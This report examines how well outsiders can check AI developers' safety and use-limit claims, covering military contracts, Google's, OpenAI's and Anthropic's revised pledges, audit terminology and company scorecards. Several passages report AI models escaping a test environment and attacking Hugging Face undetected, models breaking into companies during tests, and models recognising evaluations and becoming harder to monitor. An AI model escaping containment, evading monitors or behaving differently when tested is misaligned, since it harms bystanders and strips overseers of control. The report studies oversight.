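# Corporate Assurances and External Verification of AI Safety in Military and Commercial Use

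## What do AI companies ask others to take on trust?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models sell them to consumers, businesses and governments. They also publish statements that they tested a model before release, that they watch for misuse, and that customers may not put the model to certain uses. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build models at or near the current limit of capability. Self-assurance is a statement by such a company that rests on its own checks. External verification is a check of that statement by someone whom neither the company nor its customer controls.

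Two statements from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, illustrate the kinds of claims that need checking. In February 2026 the company agreed to put its models on classified systems of the Pentagon, the US defence department. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, or uses the company says it will never permit: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The company wrote that the way it runs the models "will enable us to independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". On 3 September it released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that internal and external testers tried to talk the model out of its refusals, and that automated monitoring for misbehaviour now covers all the work Astra does with software tools for outside customers.

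The February statement is a use-limit claim, which concerns what customers do or cannot do with the product. The September statement is a safety claim, which concerns a model or the company's own practices. Evidence for one kind of claim is mostly useless for the other. Testing in OpenAI's offices cannot show what an intelligence analyst asked the model, and even with a complete log of the analyst's requests, a reviewer would not know whether the model would help a stranger break into a bank.

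OpenAI uses "independently" in the February statement to mean that it can check without relying on the Pentagon's word. Anyone outside the two organisations still has to trust OpenAI's account of the result.

### Safeguards, and where the model runs

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a supplier's product, and contracts make it binding. Anthropic's terms for customers who buy through a reseller, for example, allow use only in line with its usage policy. But the public policy may not be the one that applies to a given customer. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes contractual exceptions to the general policy for selected government agencies that use its model, Claude.

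Written rules cannot prevent misuse on their own, so developers add technical safeguards around a model, known as a safety stack. The stack consists of the refusals the model learned in training, filters, and monitoring. It includes classifiers, which are programs that flag or block certain requests or outputs. OpenAI's February claim relies heavily on classifiers that the company runs and updates itself.

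Whether a supplier can log and filter requests to its model depends on how the model is deployed. In a cloud deployment, the model runs in a data centre and the customer reaches it over a network, so whoever operates the service can in principle log and filter each request. In an on-premise deployment, the model runs on machines that the customer controls. In an edge deployment, it runs on a device at the point of use, such as a phone, a vehicle or a drone, and may work with no connection to the supplier. OpenAI says that its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only, and cites the possible use of edge devices in autonomous lethal weapons as a reason. But a customer can also shut the supplier out of a cloud deployment, in which case the supplier sees no more than it would if the model ran on the customer's own machines.

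The reference document for a developer's safety claims is its safety framework, a published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In response, OpenAI isolated the model more tightly during development and required an evaluation of its behaviour before staff could use it, among other measures.

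### Who holds the evidence

AI developers hold nearly all the evidence for their safety claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could open to an inspector, including versions of the model with most safeguards removed, raw test logs, monitoring dashboards, records of computing power, board minutes, and the message threads in which staff approve a release or raise concerns. Outsiders see some of this by invitation, under contracts whose terms rarely become public, and the developer can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what is published. Lawsuits may also give outsiders access. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices in November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI, which had backed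 a requirement for annual independent audits a month earlier, called the suit unfair.

The evidence needed to disprove a safety claim depends on how much the claim asserts. "We monitor all tool use" is false if the logs contain tool use with no monitor running. "The new model misbehaves less than the old one" fails if a sound repeat of the comparison gives the opposite result. Both claims could be true of a model that is still dangerous in ways the tests missed. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

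A
 claim that is true of one version of a model may also not apply to another. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others, disclosed an attack by an autonomous AI agent. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test, and that its monitoring failed to flag what the models were doing. Anthropic's models broke into three companies during separate tests, which ran without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on public versions. These incidents don't contradict claims about the public products, but Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI reasonably inferred that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the settings in which the models run.

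Evidence about a use-limit claim is more scattered. The operator of the model may have the requests and the answers. If a separate company owns the data centre, that cloud provider has records of traffic and computing load but may not be able to read the content. An integrator, a firm that builds the model into a larger product such as a logistics or intelligence system, knows what the product does with each answer, while the developer may see only a stream of requests from one account. Only the customer knows what happened next. A request to sort a list of phone contacts looks much the same whether the list came from a kidnapping inquiry or from a sweep of a whole city.

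In some deployments, the supplier cannot see how its technology is used. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon deploys it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that, in the same filing, the company said it cannot manipulate Claude on classified military networks. Anthropic had a legal interest in saying so, because the government was calling it a supply-chain risk on the ground that it might interfere. If Anthropic's account is right, only the customer has evidence of how it uses the technology.

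A tasking order that set the model to track Americans in bulk could disprove a company's claim about use limits, as could a mission record showing that the model directed a weapon without human approval. OpenAI's contract bars deliberate surveillance, so an investigator would also need evidence that any surveillance was deliberate. Such records would normally be kept on classified networks. Some OpenAI staff hold clearances and, the company says, stay "in the loop", but people with clearances cannot freely publish what they see.

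Even the written limits are hard to obtain. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which the news site The Intercept obtained only by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. One document contained a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract does not include it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then hours later told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation. The Intercept had asked for final contracts only, and no document it received was marked as a draft. OpenAI may well be right, but an outsider could not tell from the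 papers.

### Who does the checking

People who work on product standards sort checks by who performs them. Under the international definitions given in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a first-party check comes from the organisation that provides what is being checked, a second-party check from someone with a user's interest in it, and a third-party check from someone independent of both. *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, treats government as a separate, fourth role where regulation is involved.

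OpenAI's own tests of Astra are first-party checks. According to the filing that Axios described, the Pentagon can test Claude before deploying it. That would be a second-party check, because the Pentagon would be acting as a buyer, not a regulator. When OpenAI monitors compliance with its red lines, the seller is checking the buyer, which fits the product definitions less neatly. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second-party audit as one in which one party to a contract, or someone it hires, examines whether the other party keeps to the terms. OpenAI's "independent" verification is therefore a second-party check, and the public hears the result as OpenAI's own assurance.

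The term "third party" is also ambiguous. Raji and colleagues note that some people use it for a consultant the audited company hires, although others would not count that as external oversight. A NIST presentation acknowledges that third parties, too, have a financial interest in the assessment.

Four more words describe what a checker does or produces, and press releases tend to blur them.

- An *evaluation* is a test of what a model does or can do. The developer can run it, and so can anyone else with enough access.
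- An *audit* is an outside examination of a company's claims and practices against a standard, using non-public information. It may include several evaluations. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of confidence for such audits, which they call AI Assurance Levels.
- A *transparency report* is the company's own publication about its models or conduct. The "system card" that accompanies a new model is a common form.
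- A *certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. StandardsPortal's *Conformity assessment approaches* leaves no certifying role to sellers or buyers.

In standards terminology, a seller's own statement that its product meets the requirements is a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps write that buyers and regulators generally accept such declarations where a failure would do little harm, or where there are suitable penalties or ways to remove a bad product from the market. The Astra overview resembles a supplier's declaration, except that the requirements also come from the company, in its Preparedness Framework.

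### Why a reader cannot settle these claims alone

Much of the evidence is confidential, sometimes for good reason. Developers withhold details of how a model might help someone make a chemical or biological weapon because those details would help anyone trying to make one. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed giving auditors privileged, secure access to private information and letting them report whether the developer's claims are accurate.

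Even if AI companies published all their results, most readers would need experts to interpret them. For example, OpenAI reports in its Astra overview that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may misbehave half as often, but the drop may also be due in part to the monitor catching less. OpenAI says in the same overview that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The evaluation group Apollo Research, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in Apollo's tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment (whether it behaves as people intend), because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

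Safety findings can also go out of date, because the model, the software around it and its users' habits change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and the NIST presentation includes the question, "What about assurances next week?" OpenAI's promise to keep updating its classifiers is good for safety but makes checking harder, because the safety stack that someone examined in March may not be the one in use in June. Standards bodies deal with this by repeating the checks for as long as a certificate is to stay valid, a practice they call "surveillance".

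### Who is exposed if a claim is false

In commercial use, the people at risk are mainly users, who may act on false medical information, run faulty code or lose private data. Bystanders are also at risk. Hugging Face, for example, was not a customer in the test that led to the break-in. In military use, errors and broken limits harm the people an armed force targets or watches, who are less likely to have agreed to the risk. Anthropic has said that Claude performs tasks for US national security agencies that include intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Pentagon has pressed four developers to allow "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Someone may be killed because a faulty analysis put them on a target list, and someone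 under surveillance may never find out. These people have no contract with the supplier to enforce, and they are badly placed to report that a red line has been crossed.

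## What limits have AI companies promised since 2018, and which have they withdrawn?

Since 2018 the largest AI developers have published limits on weapons and surveillance work, signed commitments to governments about testing, and written rules for when they would stop training a model. Nearly all of these promises are voluntary, so breaking one carries no legal penalty in itself. The companies have withdrawn or rewritten many of them.

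### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

Project Maven was a Pentagon initiative that used AI to analyse footage from surveillance drones to help choose targets. Google was the Pentagon's partner on the project, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens resigned the following month, though Nolan says "several" did. Google then decided not to renew the contract.

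Days later, on 7 June, Google published its AI Principles. They included a list of applications that the company would not "design or deploy":

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury"
- surveillance technologies "violating internationally accepted norms"
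- anything whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The list was much narrower than a ban on military work. Google wrote in the same post that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The list may not even have ruled out Maven. Google could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to label objects in drone footage, and that any injury would result from someone else's later decision.

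Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how Google would be held accountable for following them. A later edition of Google's *AI Principles* adds a note under the list that it "may evolve", which leaves the company room to change it.

In practice, Google's own staff had been the check on the company, but that check seems to have weakened after 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose, despite a new letter of protest.

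### Three companies loosen their limits on military use

OpenAI's original rule was broader than Google's. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to Biddle (2024) in *Experts fear OpenAI quiet deletion of the ban on use of ChatGPT*. The new version dropped the words "military and warfare" and told users not to harm themselves or others, giving developing or using weapons as an example.

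OpenAI did not draw attention to the deletion. The changelog in its *Usage Policies* (2025) describes the January 2024 update as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The deletion became news two days after the update, when The Intercept published *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024).

To explain the change, an OpenAI spokesperson told Army Technology that the company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure widely used open-source software, and that the old ban on "military" use might have forbidden this work. The old wording was probably too broad, but OpenAI could have fixed that by making an exception for defensive cybersecurity and keeping the ban on warfare. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* reports that OpenAI's spokesperson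 would not say whether the remaining rule against harming others excludes military use in general. In a comment republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, managing director Sarah Myers West called the new language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

Meta's policy for its Llama models, which anyone can download, barred military and warfare uses. In November 2024, Meta announced an exception for US defence and national security agencies and the contractors that support them, but kept the ban for other users. Meta could always do little to check compliance with the ban, because it cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines.

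In February 2025, Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025) quotes the replacement, a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with users' goals, social responsibility, and principles of international law and human rights.

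Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a blog post by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, who leads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones. Governments and standards bodies had meanwhile published common frameworks that companies could use. They also argued that there was a global competition for leadership in AI, that democracies should win it, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to support national security.

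The post does not mention the old list or its removal. Parts of the list survive in weaker form: Google still promises to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks, and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It has not replaced the specific pledges on weapons and surveillance. An outsider could have proved a breach of the old weapons pledge by finding a weapon, but proving that Google's oversight of a weapons project was not "appropriate" would require knowing how the oversight worked.

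In the same post, Google expanded its commitments on testing and securing its models while relaxing its limits on what customers could do with its technology. It announced a new edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, with added recommendations on protecting models from theft, a procedure for preventing misuse of dangerous capabilities, and a section on AI systems that might deliberately undermine human control.

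The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and reversed course between 2024 and 2026 (reported in Krishan, 2026, *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). This overstates Google's change, because its 2018 principles expressly allowed military work to continue. Still, each company discussed above ended with fewer stated limits on military use than it started with.

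### Commitments made to governments

While companies were loosening their rules on military customers, they were also making safety promises to governments. In July 2023, seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more, including the defence contractor Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

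There were eight commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), from a US privacy group, summarises them:

1. test the security of AI systems before releasing them
2. share information about managing AI risks
3. invest in cybersecurity safeguards
4. explore rewards for people who find vulnerabilities
5. research watermarks and similar ways to identify AI-generated content
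6. report publicly on what systems can do and where they fall short
7. research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy
8. deploy more advanced AI systems.

The last of these is hardly a limit, and none of the eight restricts who may buy a model or what an armed force may do with it, so a company could honor them all and still sell to the Pentagon without conditions. EPIC also noted that the White House had given no way to hold the companies accountable, and called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules.

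At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, with thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

This was formally a promise to stop, but each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had reached them, and faced no penalty for judging wrongly.

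Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks when they began to require developers to publish their own. Anthropic's later revisions to its framework therefore matter to other companies and governments too.

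### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

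Anthropic began adjusting the details of its policy within about a year. In October 2024 it admitted on its policy page that it had fallen short of the letter of the policy in a few places. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. The new version of the policy extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, on the ground that rushing made the tests worse, and added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research.

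Anthropic's revision of May 2025 is harder to classify as a withdrawal. That month the company first activated ASL-3, the first level above its baseline. It also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the access and skill to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the threats at this level did not call for protection against so few people. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, has said that some people believed the company was aiming to stop such insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time it had.

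The large change came on 24 February 2026. The table compares Version 2.2 (2025) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Version 3.0 (2026). "Model weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
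|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic will pause training of a model that needs ASL-3 security until that security is in place. | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. |
| Competitors without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements, but must then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. | Stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry. If Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, its board and the Trust must approve. |
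| Theft of model weights by states | Protection is a requirement once a model can dramatically speed up AI progress. | Protection at this level is a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic promises research projects on security. |
| Outside checks | A third party reviews, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its procedures. | The yearly review continues. An outside expert must also review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. |

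Anthropic also promised to publish those risk reports every three to six months and to keep a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "public goals" rather than "hard commitments".

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND, for instance, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

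These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest defence. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required defences in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the business so much that the effect would be similar. He also argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have brought enormous costs, which created pressure to find that it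 hadn't.

This last argument is probably the best one for changing the policy, but it also supports an independent check. If commercial pressure was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models, one remedy is to reduce the consequences of an honest assessment for the company, which Anthropic did. Another is to have an outsider assess the models. Version 3.0 takes only a small step towards that, because the outside review applies only to models far more capable than those Anthropic had in February 2026, and Anthropic decides both whether a model qualifies and whether the redactions are significant.

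Critics objected more to how Anthropic had described its old policy than to the new one. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that you have not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Another commenter said that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Others pointed to the money that Anthropic's leaders stood to make.

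Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". But he notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that version 2.2 already allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor raced ahead without any. He also said in the discussion that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and to whom.

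Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company won't follow. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have brought far more scrutiny than publishing a report that admits the risk is high. They also write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework", since it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

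Anthropic has kept revising its commitments, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). An April update strengthened outside review by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers. In July the company agreed to disclose publicly, at a high level, when it redacts a risk report. But the July update also reduced the number of staff who must see the unredacted report, from all regular-clearance employees to at least 200. The reduction matters because version 3.0 had relied on many employees seeing the full text, so that they could object if the public version hid too much.

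The definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when Anthropic must get an outside review, has also changed twice since February. Under the July wording, a model counts only if AI tools have made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been and the overall pace has also accelerated. Anthropic says the threshold has been hard to define, which is believable, but an outside reviewer has no say in where it is set.

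Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises. By July 2026, those promises were weaker. Krishan reports that the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had attached similar conditions to its pledge to pause, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs entirely. They were not necessarily following Anthropic, since all of the companies faced the same competition. But little remains of the promise companies made in Seoul to stop if they could not make a model safe enough.

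### Reasonable adjustments or broken promises?

Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits rather than assume that change is bad. By that standard, Anthropic has the best case of the three companies that published detailed reasons. It explained the problem at length, kept its existing safeguards, and left the old versions online for comparison. OpenAI's ban on military use had a real problem, but the company removed much more than fixing it required.

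Google's case is the weakest, at least on surveillance. Competition between countries may be a good reason to work with democratic governments on defence, but the 2018 principles already allowed much of that work. It is harder to see why competition required Google to drop its specific commitment against surveillance that violates international norms. Google could reply that its general commitment to international law and human rights still covers the worst cases, but an outsider would find it much harder to show that Google had broken the general commitment than the specific one.

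The critics are right that nobody could have relied on these promises, even while they stood. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could change their rules without the agreement of any customer, government or member of the public. Anthropic needed its own board's approval, after consulting the Trust. The companies also withdrew promises that had become harder to keep. OpenAI deleted its ban when it already had a Pentagon agency as a partner, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it expected to have to act on it within a few years. Anthropic's revision may well have been wise, but anyone who took a job there because of the old policy would still have been misled about how firm it was.

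A promise that a company can rewrite may still influence what it does in the meantime. Karnofsky credits the Responsible Scaling Policy with leading Anthropic to build classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which required work from many teams with other priorities. He doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without something like the policy. He is defending his employer and his own project, but his account is specific, and it is consistent with Anthropic putting the safeguards in place in 2025 before it was sure that its models needed them.

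### Promises still being made

Companies have continued to add rules as well as remove them. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) adds the company's national security principles to its general usage policies, including a requirement for approval before some national security and law enforcement uses. In under three years, OpenAI has gone from banning military use, to not mentioning it, to allowing some of it with approval. OpenAI must now make a decision about such customers and may keep a record of it, but outsiders will learn little unless the company publishes its decisions.

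In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which proposes limits on the behaviour of the models themselves. The draft, described that month by the technology magazine THE Journal, puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to complete it.

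These promises are easier to test than most of those above. Someone with access to a model could give it a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, or try to shut it down halfway through, and see what happens. A bad result would show that Microsoft had not delivered what it promised, but a good one would not be conclusive, because models can recognise tests. The promises cannot be tested yet, because Microsoft had not used the draft in training at the time of publication and plans to revise the text before it guides development from 2027.

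## Have companies kept the promises that outsiders can score?

Several groups of researchers have compared what AI companies promised with what they later published. In the most direct comparison, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments, which were first made in July 2023. Each score is the share of 30 indicators for which the researchers found published evidence that the company had done what it promised. The average was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%.

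### From eight commitments to 480 judgements

The White House document was three pages long and did not define what would count as keeping a commitment. Companies promised, for example, to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". Wang and colleagues turned each commitment into two to seven yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the document, and wrote criteria for each indicator. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for trust and safety teams, which required a company to publicly identify such a team and to have documents indicating that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

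Two of the four authors separately scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%. All four then discussed the rest until they agreed. They blame much of the initial disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.

The researchers counted only material that the companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. This is fair in one sense, because each company controls its own score. But a newspaper could have exposed a broken promise without lowering the company's score.

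The commitment to protect model weights from theft is an example of how the researchers score companies. This commitment has three indicators, and the table gives the researchers' reasoning for three companies.

| Indicator | Anthropic | Amazon | Adobe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps weights in a secure environment | Yes: describes two-party controls and other measures to protect weights | Yes: describes how its cloud service secures weights | No evidence found |
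| Has a programme to detect insider threats | Yes: its Responsible Scaling Policy indicates that one exists | No: nothing specific to its Nova models | No evidence found |
| Limits access to weights to staff who need it | No: describes tools for managing access, but not specifically to weights | No evidence found | No evidence found |
| Score | 67% | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic's point for insider threats shows that a "yes" can mean little. The point depends on whether a programme exists, not on which insiders it could stop, so the company's decision in May 2025 to drop sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard would probably not have affected it.

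Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The average is sensitive to the judgement on one company, Palantir. The paper's text lists it among the zeros, but the tables in one version give it full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. Half of the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, so the researchers gave them the points by default. Without these indicators, the overall average would fall below 50%.

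Companies could also earn points while doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, because the White House had not said how to weigh good conduct against bad.

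Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Membership itself could earn points for sharing information, which explains a small part of the gap. The companies that signed first also scored higher than those that signed later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to what the first group already did. If so, a high score may reflect a company's existing practices more than any effect of the promise.

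### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could therefore have protected its model weights well and still scored zero for weight security because it published nothing about those protections.

Some silence is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company detects insiders would be useful to an insider. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much risk. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people who report flaws, which is harder to excuse because a reward scheme works only if people know about it.

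The researchers did not always accept companies' published accounts of how they had met the commitments. Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave that point only for sharing information that was not already public. These disputes are about what the commitments meant, and the White House never appointed anyone to settle them.

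### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on how responsibly they develop and release AI, which covers more than whether they kept their promises. It uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected the evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered.

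Seven outside experts then gave the grades. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford; Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing; and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the results and kept the individual grades confidential.

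In the table, "existential safety" means preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are Chinese, Mistral is French, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
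| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leading companies all got their best grade in information sharing. That domain partly rewards agreement and cooperation with outsiders. Its indicators include whether the company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could reasonably reply that it never promised to do either.

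The institute writes that it cannot verify what individual companies claim and "must assume official reports are truthful". It also finds it hard to tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just not disclosing its work. The experts disagreed about how to judge missing information. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others credited the companies because nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. Chinese companies may also publish fewer voluntary promises because they deal with regulators in other ways, so the institute gave the panel a summary of Chinese rules for each domain.

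Grading from disclosures can also penalise companies for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests fitted in with its internal use of new models, and it admitted that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use. The advice is good, but the other companies may have the same problem, and they avoided the criticism by not answering the question.

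#### Military work

The 2026 edition added an indicator for military use, one of nine under current harms. The institute listed each company's contracts, partnerships and stated limits, and warned the panel that some entries relied on contested or unverified reports.

The expert panel criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", referring to its Pentagon work and to press reports that Claude may have been involved in choosing targets for a February 2026 strike that hit a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied this, and the US military was still investigating when the institute compiled its evidence. The panel also praised Anthropic's red lines on domestic surveillance, and the company's B- for current harms was the highest grade in that domain. The Index recommends that Anthropic establish stronger safeguards for military use.

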